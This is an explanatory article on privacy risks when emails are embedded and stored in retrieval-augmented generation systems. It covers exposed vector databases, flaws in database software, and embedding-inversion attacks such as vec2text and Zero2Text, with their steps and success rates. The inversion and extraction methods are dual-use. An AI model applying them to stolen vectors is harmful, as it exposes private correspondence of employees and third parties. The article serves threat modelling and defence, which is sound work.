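# Privacy risks of storing embeddings of emails and other sensitive documents in retrieval systems

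## How emails become stored vectors

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a database. Organisations use it to query their own emails, contracts and records, which the model's developers never had. To make these documents searchable, software cuts them into passages and uses a model to convert each passage into an embedding, or vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This creates a privacy risk because the emails now exist in a second place and a second form, and because anyone who can query the system may get an answer drawn from a colleague's correspondence.

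Such systems are in everyday use. Microsoft automatically creates a "semantic index" for every subscription so that its Copilot assistant can find, say, an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, whatever words the colleague chose. Microsoft says the index supports the user's mailbox. Jayathilaka (2023) explained in *A deep dive into the world's smartest email AI* that the email app Shortwave built its assistant with RAG. Pinecone, whose database holds Shortwave's vectors, describes a feature that searches a user's past emails as the user types and can insert facts from them, such as a phone number, into the new message.

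### From a message to a record

Take an invented email. On 3 March Helen Marsh, head of personnel at a manufacturing firm, writes to Tom Okafor, the finance director:

> We will end Daniel Reyes's contract on 28 March. He has missed eleven weeks since his diagnosis and we cannot hold the post open. Please say nothing to the Leeds team until our solicitors reply.
>
> Separately, the boardroom projector has failed again. Can you approve a new one before the April meeting?

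Below its text, the email has Marsh's signature, with her mobile number, and a copy of an earlier message from the solicitors. A spreadsheet with the proposed settlement is attached. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, distinguishes private information, such as a medical history, from confidential information, which people share on the understanding that it stays secret. Marsh's first paragraph contains both kinds.

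Bodea and colleagues divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing starts with cleaning, in which software strips out formatting codes and, if configured to, the signature and the quoted message. It then cuts the remaining text into chunks, passages that are each embedded and stored as one unit. Developers usually set chunk size in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models read. Suppose the software splits this email at the paragraph break, producing one chunk about the dismissal and another about the projector.

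An embedding model, which research papers also call the encoder, then turns each chunk into a vector. Jack Morris's 2024 article in The Gradient, *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, describes a typical case. The tokens pass through the layers of a neural network, which averages the results into a single vector of, for example, 768 numbers, regardless of the chunk's length. Nobody can tell what an individual number stands for, because the model is trained only to give similar texts similar vectors. A vector database stores the vectors, usually with their text and metadata, and finds those nearest to a query.

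Two weeks later Okafor types, "When does Daniel Reyes leave?" The same embedding model turns his question into a vector, and the database looks for the stored vectors closest to it. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from -1 to 1. For a query q and a chunk c it is

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The dot product q · c is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. In a simplified example with three numbers per vector instead of 768, the question is (2, 1, 2), the dismissal chunk is (1, 2, 2) and the projector chunk is (4, -4, 2).

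- **Dismissal:** the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89.
- **Projector:** the products add up to 8 - 4 + 4 = 8 again, but this chunk's vector has length 6, so the similarity is 8/18, or about 0.44.

Dividing by the lengths breaks the tie because only direction then affects the score. The database returns the highest-scoring chunks, up to a limit the developer sets. In the generation stage, the system gives the language model the question and the text of those chunks, and the model generates the answer that Reyes leaves on 28 March.

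The score doesn't depend on who is asking. If a member of the Leeds team types the same question, the dismissal chunk scores 0.89 again. A permission filter, which limits retrieval to passages the person asking is allowed to read, can keep that chunk out of the answer.

The language model works from the words of the chunk, which it could not read off the vector, so the system has to keep the words somewhere. Often they sit in the same record as the vector. A record for the dismissal chunk might look like this:

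| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | email20417#chunk1 |
| Vector | 0.041, -0.017, 0.008, … (768 numbers) |
| Chunk text | We will end Daniel Reyes's contract on 28 March. He has missed eleven weeks … |
| Sender | Helen Marsh |
| Recipients | Tom Okafor |
| Date | 3 March |
| Subject | Leeds, confidential |
| Source | Link to the full message in the mail archive |

Pinecone's *Data modeling*, a guide for developers, shows a sample record that contains a chunk's readable text, along with a title, date and web address. The guide recommends including either the text or a link to the original, and it allows 40 kilobytes of metadata per record, enough for the full text of a long email. It also recommends giving all chunks of a document a shared ID, so one search can retrieve the whole message. Qdrant's *Points*, the documentation of another vector database, describes a record as a vector with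 an optional "payload", so developers can store the text elsewhere.

In its guidance for developers, IBM lists three parts of a RAG record (vector, metadata and text) and assumes readers will immediately see that the metadata and text may be sensitive. Anyone who copies such a database can read the emails without decoding the vectors, and investigators have found databases of this kind open to the internet. The vectors matter most when the text isn't stored with them. For example, a firm may keep the text encrypted or on its own servers and send only the vectors to an outside service.

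### What a mailbox contains

Much of the public evidence about corporate email comes from Enron, a US energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published Enron employees' emails in 2003 while investigating the western US energy markets. Klimt and Yang, in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 messages from 158 users in the raw collection. A cleaned version released in 2015 has 517,401 messages from 150 users. According to the Library of Congress' catalogue entry for that version, *Enron email dataset* (2015), most of these users were senior managers.

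Researchers keep using the Enron email corpus because it is, according to *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025), one of the few large collections of real email that anyone can obtain. Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it to build *EnronQA*, a test for RAG systems with 103,638 emails and 528,304 question-answer pairs about them.

When cleaning the emails, Ryan and colleagues removed 289,303 of the 517,401 as near-duplicates, then another 35,339 because their entire text appeared inside another email. The near-duplicates include newsletters and daily reports that barely change from day to day. The second count is a better guide to quoting, though it leaves out messages that were quoted only in part. In a RAG system, each copy becomes another record. If Okafor forwards Marsh's email to a payroll clerk, Marsh's sentences about Reyes enter the database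 again under a new sender, date and list of recipients, and a rule that hides the original record doesn't hide the copy.

Signatures add a name, job title and phone number to almost every message. In a two-line email, the signature can make up most of the chunk, and it identifies the sender even if the developer left the sender field out of the metadata. Attachments can contain more than the message itself. *The Enron Corpus* (Noever, 2020) cites a separate set of 43,401 Enron attachments, about 32,000 of them Microsoft Office files. Indexing attachments adds Marsh's settlement figures to the system, but without attachments it will answer some questions badly.

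People also include secrets in routine emails. *The Enron Corpus* reports 70 links with a password written into the address, and 86 possible credit card numbers beyond the 60 that an earlier audit had found. One travel agency's email listed names, card numbers and expiry dates for eight people. Noever's total of nearly 50,000 newly found items of personal information is weaker evidence, since 96% of them are dates and phone numbers and he expects many false positives. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of what neural networks memorise, likewise found that many Enron users had emailed social security and card numbers. Such a secret takes up one line in a message about concert tickets or a hotel, so leaving out folders that look sensitive will not keep it from being stored.

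In many countries, legal privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer from disclosure in court, but showing the advice to people outside the exchange can forfeit that protection. Noever found a January 2001 email in which an outside legal consultant asked 15 Enron employees whether anyone had manipulated the electricity market and who had probably taken part. A RAG system ranks such a message by its closeness to the question, as it would any other.

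Storing emails also affects people who had no say in it. Daniel Reyes neither wrote nor received the email about his diagnosis. The solicitors wrote to a client and did not agree to have their letter indexed. At Enron, by Noever's count, investigators took no legal action against 99.83% of the people with a company address. UC San Diego, which hosts a version of the Enron corpus, asks its users to keep these people's privacy in mind. Publication has been hard to undo. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* records that one distributor withdrew two of its three versions because they still contained personal information.

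### Enron as test material

The corpus is old and comes from a single firm. The 2015 release also lacks attachments and the messages employees asked to have removed, so it probably contains fewer secrets than a live mailbox. Experiments on it may therefore understate how much could leak.

The Enron emails are public, so language models may have been trained on them. An attacker's model that seems to rebuild an Enron message from its vector could therefore be reproducing part of it from its training data. The Pythia language models, for example, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes the Enron emails. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) sampled 10,000 Enron emails of at least 100 tokens, gave the largest Pythia model a piece of each and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original. The continuation matched for about one email in twenty.

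Such tests tend to undercount extractable passages. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on Wikipedia passages with another model, OLMo 2 32B, and found that 0.61% were extractable. The share rose to 2.57% when they also counted near-matches and less likely continuations.

Ryan and colleagues report a more reassuring result. Without retrieval, models answered fewer than 5% of their Enron questions correctly, so they conclude that the models have mostly not memorised the emails. But a low score was almost guaranteed, because while building the test they discarded every question that either of two language models could answer without seeing the email. They also used one of those two models, Llama 3.1 70B, to compare answers with and without the email. *PrivacyGuard* provides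 better evidence, which suggests that memorisation could explain some reconstructions of Enron emails but is unlikely to explain most of them. Results on Enron are more reliable where researchers repeated them on text that no model could have seen.

### The belief that vectors are harmless

An embedding model has to give similar texts similar vectors, or search would not work. Someone who holds a stored vector and can use the same model may therefore embed a guess, such as "Reyes is being dismissed", and measure how close the result is to the stored vector. Morris imagines an engineer who watches a vector database fill up with random-looking numbers and concludes that the company's documents are safe because no text leaves the building. Walsh, in *"Embeddings Aren't Human Readable" And Other Nonsense*, reports that senior leaders at vector database companies told him embeddings were like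 hashes, meaningless except when compared with one another. Walsh's company sells security products, which gives it an interest in raising alarm, but the comparison is still weak. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of some data, and good hash functions give two nearly identical texts unrelated fingerprints.

A vector can take up more space than the text it represents. In Morris's example, a sentence of about 25 words becomes a 3-kilobyte vector, roughly twenty times the size of the sentence. The extra space does not prove that the vector preserves the wording, but researchers have turned some vectors back into text.

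Four kinds of attack test the belief. Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, exactly or roughly, from its embedding. A thief with only the 768 numbers could use it to recover Marsh's sentence about the contract. Attribute inference means working out a fact about a text from its embedding without reconstructing the text, such as that the email concerns someone's illness. Data extraction means getting a RAG system to reveal stored passages by asking it questions, which a curious colleague in Leeds could try from an ordinary account. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular document is in the database. Reyes could learn a lot just by confirming that the database contains a dismissal letter with his name on it.

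## Working out who could obtain the vectors and the text

The attacks that matter to a firm depend on what an attacker can obtain. A colleague with an ordinary account can get the system's answers, while someone who steals a backup disk gets whatever the firm stored on it, which may be text, vectors or both. Assessing a system therefore requires a list of every place that holds chunks, vectors or questions, even briefly.

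### Following one email and one question

A practical way to make the list is to follow one email, such as Marsh's, from machine to machine, and then one question. The list can record whether each machine receives text, vectors or both, how long it keeps them, which company runs it and who can log in.

1. **Mail archive.** The indexing software needs an account that can read every mailbox it covers, so that account's password goes on the list too. Bodea and colleagues add that people put sensitive details into documents without realising that someone will later index them.
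2. **Preparation.** The software that cleans and cuts messages can leave files behind, such as plain-text versions of attachments or a queue of chunks that failed to process. The mail system's permissions don't cover these files.
3. **Embedding provider.** Unless the firm runs the embedding model itself, every chunk goes to the provider as readable text and comes back as a vector. The contract should state how long the provider keeps each of them.
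4. **Gateway.** Some firms send this traffic through a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several AI providers and stores the keys for all of them. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways running the LiteLLM software accepted an example administrator key.
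5. **Vector database.** This entry includes replicas and test copies. A developer who copies live records to a laptop to try out a new chunk size has made another database, probably without the permission filter.
6. **Backups.** A backup contains whatever the database contained that day, including records that the firm has since deleted.
7. **The question.** Okafor's "When does Daniel Reyes leave?" goes to the embedding provider as text and to the database as a vector. It then goes to the language model as text again, along with the retrieved chunks. Even without an answer, the question reveals that someone expects Reyes to leave.
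8. **Logs, caches and analytics copies.** A log kept for debugging may record each question with all the chunks the system retrieved for it. A cache may keep vectors, so that the firm doesn't pay to embed the same text twice, or finished answers. If the cache ignores who is asking, Okafor's answer can reach Leeds. Analysts may also have exported vectors to group complaints by topic.

The list also has to include the suppliers' own suppliers. *The Force that Surrounds Us* (2025), by the security company UpGuard, describes a vector database left open to the internet at an Estonian address. UpGuard traced it to My Jedai, a Russian chatbot business with fewer than 15 employees. The database held 341 collections of documents that customers had uploaded for their own chatbots to use. One contained survey answers and email addresses from 571 people in a programme run by Canva, an Australian design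 company. UpGuard could not establish why the survey was there, and Canva may not have known to list My Jedai as a supplier. Other collections held workplace chat messages, some with links that would open shared files. My Jedai closed the database within a day of hearing about it.

### Who can reach what

The next step is to work out who could access each place on the list. The table assumes a typical set-up, in which the database stores each chunk's text beside its vector.

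| Party | What they can obtain | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who finds an open server | Text and vectors | A login and a private network; vectors only if the text is elsewhere |
| Thief of a backup | Text and vectors | Encryption, with the key kept somewhere else |
| Embedding provider | The text of every chunk and question, and their vectors | Running the model in-house |
| Hosting provider of the database | Text and vectors | Keeping or encrypting the text in-house, which leaves vectors only |
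| Administrator | Text and vectors, often logs of questions too | Separate permissions for each store, and a record of who read what |
| Ordinary user | Answers only, plus any passages the assistant quotes | The permission filter |
| Sender of an email | Nothing directly, though the message enters the index and can affect other people's answers | Rules on which incoming mail to index |

An ordinary user whose office computer can connect directly to the database moves into the outsider's row, as does anyone who finds the database's key in a colleague's script. Administrators need a separate check for each store. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that access controls on the original text do not protect the vectors, so the vector store needs its own permissions and network isolation. Removing an administrator's right to open Marsh's mailbox does not protect the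 dismissal chunk if the same person can still read the database.

A thief doesn't need much time or space. Take an archive of 1 million emails, cut into 3 chunks each, with 1,536 numbers per vector (twice as many as in the earlier example) and 4 bytes per number:

1,000,000 × 3 × 1,536 × 4 = 18,432,000,000 bytes, or about 18 GB

That fits on a cheap memory stick and takes about 25 minutes to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A nightly backup may move as much data, so the transfer might not stand out. A single mailbox would produce far less. The 2015 Enron release averages about 3,450 messages per user, which would come to 64 MB of vectors at the same size per message.

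*VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of how data can leave a company through its embeddings, reports that all the major database products use some form of quantization, which shrinks vectors by storing each number less precisely. At one byte per number, the vectors for the million-email archive take up 4.6 GB. The text would take up about 3 GB if chunks average 1,000 characters.

### Databases that anyone could open

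The outsider in the table needs no skill to get the data if nobody has set a password. Chroma, an open-source vector database, has authentication off by default, and its documentation tells developers to enable it themselves. UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet in April 2025. Its researchers requested each database's list of collections and then their contents without logging in, and 406 databases, about a third, returned data.

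UpGuard judged that most of the 406 exposed databases were experiments with little unique data in them. Several others held descriptions of hotels and apartments that any website visitor might ask about. A few were more worrying, including one filled with a company's customer support chats. The count excludes databases that were open but empty, because UpGuard grouped those with the ones that required a login. The survey therefore gives a sound count of databases that exposed any data, but only examples of those that exposed private data.

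Earlier searches had found the same problem on a smaller scale. Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*, published in August 2024, reports a search for open databases of several brands that found around 30 servers with corporate or private data. One belonged to an engineering services company and contained private email conversations. Reading the data required no hacking, since most of the products offer a web page or programming interface for viewing and exporting records. The team also found keys to Pinecone accounts in poorly protected chatbot-building tools, so paying a company to host the database doesn't protect the data if the key leaks elsewhere. In November 2024, Trend Micro counted about 240 open Chroma servers and over 70 open servers running another product, Weaviate.

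Orca Security gives no count, but its findings best show what such a leak can lead to. Its researchers found diagnoses, patient photographs, national ID numbers and employees' face-recognition records. One open database served a support desk whose customers had sent in passwords so that staff could investigate their problems. The passwords still worked, and the researchers used them to enter customers' accounts on other companies' platforms. Noever's search of the Enron corpus showed that email archives contain such messages too. A database that searches by meaning also makes a thief's work easier, because the thief can query it for passwords instead of reading every message.

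More recent scans suggest that the problem persists. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports company documents about uranium mining that anyone could search. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports 294,000 internet addresses exposing AI tools, up from 183,000 in October 2025. That total covers 43 tools of many kinds, so it doesn't show how many were vector databases.

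Most of these investigators sell protection against the leaks they describe, and they publish their most striking examples. But their basic check, whether a server returns records to a stranger, is simple and has a yes-or-no answer. The scans can't establish what share of all vector databases is open, because a scanner on the public internet can't reach the ones inside private networks.

### Flaws in the database software

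A password protects a database only if the server checks it before acting on a request. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) showed that a Python version of Chroma's server could download and run a model chosen by the person making a request before checking whether that person had logged in. The server then refused the request, but the attacker's code had already run. Through that code, the attacker could reach all the data on the server's disk and any passwords and keys available to the server, which might include the key to the embedding provider.

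The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-45829. HiddenLayer, the AI security company where Tonglet works, rated its severity 10 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), the US government's record, shows that rating but no assessment of its own. Tonglet reports that 73% of the Chroma servers HiddenLayer found on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the affected versions. The share of vulnerable servers is probably lower, because those versions also include a separate server, written in Rust, that the flaw doesn't affect.

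HiddenLayer says it tried to reach Chroma's developers four times between February and April 2026, then published in May after getting no reply. The Python server had no fix then. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists every version from 1.0.0 onward as affected, and OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public list of flaws in open-source software, marks its June entry "No fix available". In September, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) added a closely related flaw, which an attacker can use only after logging in with permission to change collections. That entry lists releases from 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 as affected and names no fixed release. Firms running the Python server should assume that both flaws remain until Chroma names a release that fixes them.

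Tonglet advises switching to the Rust server and letting only trusted machines connect. However, HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that the Rust server looks up a collection by its ID alone, without checking which customer owns it. Anyone with a login and the right ID could read or change another customer's records, including, according to HiddenLayer, on Chroma's own hosted service. The IDs are too long to guess, but they can appear in logs, which is another reason to put logs on the list. In a separate advisory, HiddenLayer (2026) explains that a firm can't always fix this with its own permission software, because some requests don't identify the customer whose data they concern.

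Other vector databases besides Chroma have had security flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) describes a flaw in Milvus that let unauthorized users in through a connection open by default. Its developers fixed the flaw in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10. Established databases can also be exposed by flaws in the software around them. Drupal's *amazee.ai Private AI Provider* (2026) warns about a website add-on that stores vectors in PostgreSQL, a widely used general-purpose database. The add-on failed to sanitize the filter values it received, so an attacker could insert their own database commands.

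Keeping the database off the public internet helps protect it when someone forgets to set a password, and against many undiscovered flaws. It does little for a firm that stores its records on a shared hosted service, where the attacker may be another customer. That firm depends on the host to keep customers' data separate, or on having given the host only unreadable data.

### Stolen text and stolen vectors

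In the cases that the surveys describe in detail, the people who found the data could read the text stored beside the vectors, so they did not need embedding inversion. A firm that stores readable text this way gains nothing by disguising the vectors. It should focus on requiring logins, limiting network access, encrypting backups and indexing less data.

Inversion matters where vectors travel or survive without their text:

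- A firm keeps the chunks on its own servers and sends a hosted database only vectors and record IDs.
- A firm encrypts the chunk text but leaves the vectors readable, because ordinary similarity search has to calculate with them.
- Someone deletes an email and its chunks, but the vectors stay in the search index or an old backup.
- A cache stores each vector under a fingerprint of the text, or a log records the vectors of people's questions.
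- Analysts receive an export of vectors, or a partner company receives one as supposedly anonymous data.

In each case, opening a few records will show what else is in them. If the firm moved only the chunk text, the record for Marsh's email still shows that the head of personnel wrote to the finance director on 3 March under the subject "Leeds, confidential". A thief could guess a good deal from that without using the vector. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends separately securing the table that links vector IDs to source documents. This stops the thief from looking up the original but doesn't remove the information in the vector itself.

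The surveys might suggest that inversion is a theoretical concern, since Orca's researchers found working passwords in plain text and Legit Security mentions inversion only as something an attacker could also do. Criminals usually use the easiest method, and so far readable text has been easy to find.

Yet the firms in the list above often went to some trouble to separate or delete their text, and firms commonly stop there because they believe vectors are harmless. Walsh heard that belief from leaders of vector database companies. *VectorSmuggle* plausibly traces it to the databases' early use in search and recommendation systems, where embeddings came from material that was already public. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of RAG security, draws the opposite conclusion for private text, arguing that once an attacker reaches the index, inversion makes the database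 a weak link in the whole system. The surveys can't settle the matter because their researchers were looking for readable data and had little reason to report a server that held only vectors. The researchers also didn't count how many firms store vectors apart from text.

The reply is convincing for those firms, but the objection still holds for the rest. When a firm has moved the text away from the vectors, the move protects the text only to the extent that the vectors are hard to invert.

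## Estimating how much wording can be recovered from a vector

Inverting a vector is much easier for a thief who can also use the embedding model that made it. Many thieves can, because firms tend to rely on the same few models, which anyone can download or pay to use. With this query access, a thief can check any guess against the stolen vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, describe inversion as a search for the text whose vector is most similar to the stolen one:

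x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model and x̂ is the best guess. A similarity of exactly 1 means the guess is right, as long as two different texts almost never share a vector. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, point out that two texts can share a vector in principle, because the averaging inside an embedding model loses information, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that this was a problem in practice.

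An attacker cannot try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000^32, or about 10^143, texts of 32 tokens. Attacks therefore differ mainly in how they generate guesses worth checking.

### From loose words to sentences

In 2020 Song and Raghunathan trained models to predict which words a text contained, but not their order. Li and colleagues tried this approach on five embedding models and found that it mostly returned words such as "I", "the" and "to". It recovered less than 3% of named entities, such as people and places. Even a correct set of words can mislead, because words like "Marsh", "Reyes" and "dismissed" don't show who lost a job.

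Li and colleagues instead trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write out the sentence word by word from its vector. This recovered around 40% of the named entities in casual chat and around 15% in text based on Wikipedia. For one question about Fresno, the attack missed the city's name seven times out of ten, although most of its outputs were still questions about a city's population in 2010.

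This attack produces a sentence in one go, without checking it against the vector. Morris and colleagues trained the same kind of attack against another embedding model, GTR-base, and it recovered roughly half of the tokens but no complete texts.

### How vec2text corrects its guesses

The method that Morris and colleagues developed, vec2text, adds the missing check. It uses two trained models and works in rounds:

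1. **First guess.** An inversion model, trained on millions of texts paired with their vectors, turns the stolen vector into a text.
2. **Re-embedding.** The attacker sends this text to the embedding model and gets its vector.
3. **Comparison.** The program subtracts the guess's vector from the stolen one, which shows in which direction the guess is off.
4. **Correction.** A second model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess. From these it produces a revised text.
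5. **Repetition.** The revised text becomes the new guess, for up to 50 rounds in the published experiments.

Morris and colleagues show the process on a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first row below is the initial guess.

| Round | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
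| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

Round 4 matches the original, including the comma in the date. A thief who stopped at round 2, which already scores 0.99, would have a fluent sentence with the wrong day and the wrong town. A guess at Marsh's email with 18 March in place of 28 March might score just as high. But the thief could embed the same sentence with every possible date and keep the one closest to the stolen vector.

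Vec2text depends mainly on repeatedly comparing the vectors of its guesses with the stored vector. Morris and colleagues also trained a corrector that never saw the vectors of its own guesses, and after 50 rounds it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. The attack recovered 50.0% of texts in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, and 51.6% when it started from the inversion model's guess. A firm could therefore hamper vec2text by restricting who can query its embedding model, but only if that model is private.

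### What the 92% depends on

In its best-known result, vec2text recovered 92% of texts word for word. The texts were Wikipedia passages that Morris and colleagues had cut to 32 tokens (about 24 words) and embedded with GTR-base. The inversion model had trained on 5 million passages from the same source.

The attack also used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each round instead of one. With a beam of eight, each of the eight candidates yields eight revisions, and the program keeps the eight of those 64 whose vectors are closest to the target. The exact-match rate, the share of texts recovered word for word, depends heavily on this setting:

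| Embedding model | Length of texts | One candidate, 50 rounds | Beam search, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Most of the failed reconstructions in the last row were still close to the original. Token F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a reconstruction lacks tokens from the original or contains extra ones. At 81 tokens, the average F1 was still 84. Marsh's paragraph about Reyes has 35 words, or roughly 45 tokens, which puts it between the two lengths tested.

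Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran these experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token texts, almost the same as the original figures. They used the inversion models that Morris and colleagues had published, so the rerun confirms what those models can do but doesn't show that an attacker could train equally good ones.

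Seputis and colleagues did not reproduce the 60.9% that Morris and colleagues reported for short texts embedded with the OpenAI model, and got 4.8% instead. Morris and colleagues never released their inversion model for 32 tokens, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one for 128 tokens. The low figure shows that an inversion model trained for one length can fail badly at another, but it does not refute the original claim. A thief cannot tell the length of the text from the vector, because the vector's size is fixed. Running several inversion models and keeping the closest result would get around this, but would take several times as much computation.

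Seputis and colleagues also tested leaked passwords, embedding each one on its own. They recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "sandy13", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones from the OpenAI model's vectors, but none from GTR-base vectors, for reasons they could not establish. A password has little meaning for an embedding model to capture, so the OpenAI result suggests that vectors preserve more than the gist of a text. It is weaker evidence about a password in the middle of an email, where the surrounding words also shape the vector.

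### Newer commercial models

OpenAI has since released newer embedding models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text from scratch against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and, for comparison, GTR-base. They tested 800 texts of each of five types, each 60 to 80 characters long. Marsh's sentence about Reyes's absence and diagnosis is 80 characters long, so the test covers texts the size of one revealing sentence.

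Three of the types are instructions people might give a chatbot. Elaasar and Lopes selected the health-related ones by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital", and had a language model paraphrase the general ones. The other two types are Wikipedia passages and short pieces of code. The table gives the exact-match rates, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
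|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The OpenAI model's vectors were the easiest to invert for every type of text. They are also the longest, with 1,536 numbers, compared with 1,024 for Mistral's and 768 for GTR-base's. But the three models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that shorter vectors would make text harder to recover.

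Many of the inexact reconstructions were close. On BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts token by token, reconstructions of every type of prose averaged more than 87 out of 100 for every embedding model. A reconstruction can score high even when its meaning has changed. In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as a question about its symptoms and treatment. Some of their examples are outside the 60 to 80 character range of the main test, so they show the kinds of error but not how often each occurs.

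**Training cost.** The inversion model and corrector for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours to train on five GPUs, or 308 GPU-hours. Training them for all three embedding models took about 773 GPU-hours. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, an attacker would pay around $300 to train the pair for the OpenAI model, plus the price of embedding the training texts, which Morris and colleagues put at $35 for 5 million passages of 70 tokens in 2023. An attacker pays these costs once and can then use the trained models on any number of vectors from any firm that uses the same embedding model.

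Elaasar and Lopes did not test how well the attack does with no vector, or with the vector of a different text. Without such a baseline, it is unclear how much of the 47.4% came from the vector and how much from the predictability of the texts. Many health questions begin with the same few words, which a language model can guess without the vector.

Two comparisons suggest that the vectors contributed a great deal. On the health-related instructions, the attack's score ranged from 14.8% to 47.4% across the three embedding models, even though the texts and the training corpus were the same. If the predictability of the text explained everything, the scores would probably have been similar. Li and colleagues also ran a baseline without the vector for their own attack. Given only the first word of a chat message and the preceding conversation, GPT-2 scored 23 out of 100 for words in common with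 the original, while the attack with a vector scored between 60 and 72.

Smaller differences in the table are less reliable. With 800 texts, the 47.4% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way from sampling alone. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a second training run.

A more determined attacker would probably recover more than 47.4% of these short texts, though the experiments don't show how much more. Elaasar and Lopes ran their attack for at most five rounds, kept only one candidate and stopped early if the similarity no longer improved. Morris and colleagues used up to 50 rounds, and beam search, which keeps several candidates, at least doubled their exact-match rate in all three tests. Elaasar and Lopes also trained their models on passages of up to 128 tokens but tested them on much shorter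 texts, a kind of mismatch that greatly reduced accuracy for Seputis and colleagues.

These results also come from health questions typed to a chatbot, so they can't be generalized to patient records. Morris and colleagues tested clinical notes separately, focusing on names.

### Attacks that need no training for each model

Vec2text requires training a new pair of models for every embedding model. *ALGEN* (2025) estimates that Li and colleagues' attack needed about 100,000 training samples and that vec2text needed between 1 million and 5 million. Some newer attacks replace this training with more work on each stolen vector.

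ZSinvert, published in 2025, uses an ordinary language model to propose texts and the embedding model to score them. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) summarises the method. The language model starts writing from an open-ended prompt, and a beam search builds a rough draft by keeping the candidates whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one. The language model then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the draft, and the same similarity score is used to select which versions to keep.

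The search needs no examples of texts paired with vectors, so an attacker can use it on a new embedding model the same day, but it is less accurate than methods that learn from such examples. ZSinvert tends to recover the key information in a text but recovers the exact wording much less reliably. For Marsh's email, a paraphrase such as "Daniel's employment ends in late March after a long illness" would do nearly as much harm as the original.

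In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of queries. Their attack builds the text one token at a time. At each step, a small language model proposes up to 1,000 candidates for the next token, and a second embedding model on the attacker's own computer embeds the resulting texts. The attacker sends only the most promising texts to the real embedding model. By comparing the two models' vectors for these texts, the program can estimate the vectors that the real model would return for the others.

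It makes this estimate with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear relation without overreacting to a few data points. If the rows of E are the local vectors of the texts sent so far and the rows of V are the vectors that came back, the conversion matrix is

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀV

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant, 0.1 in the experiments, that keeps the fit stable. Multiplying a local vector by W gives an approximate vector in the stolen one's format. The program ranks each candidate by how natural it looks to the language model and how close its approximate vector is to the target. It gives the second measure more weight as W becomes more accurate, then refits W after every batch of queries.

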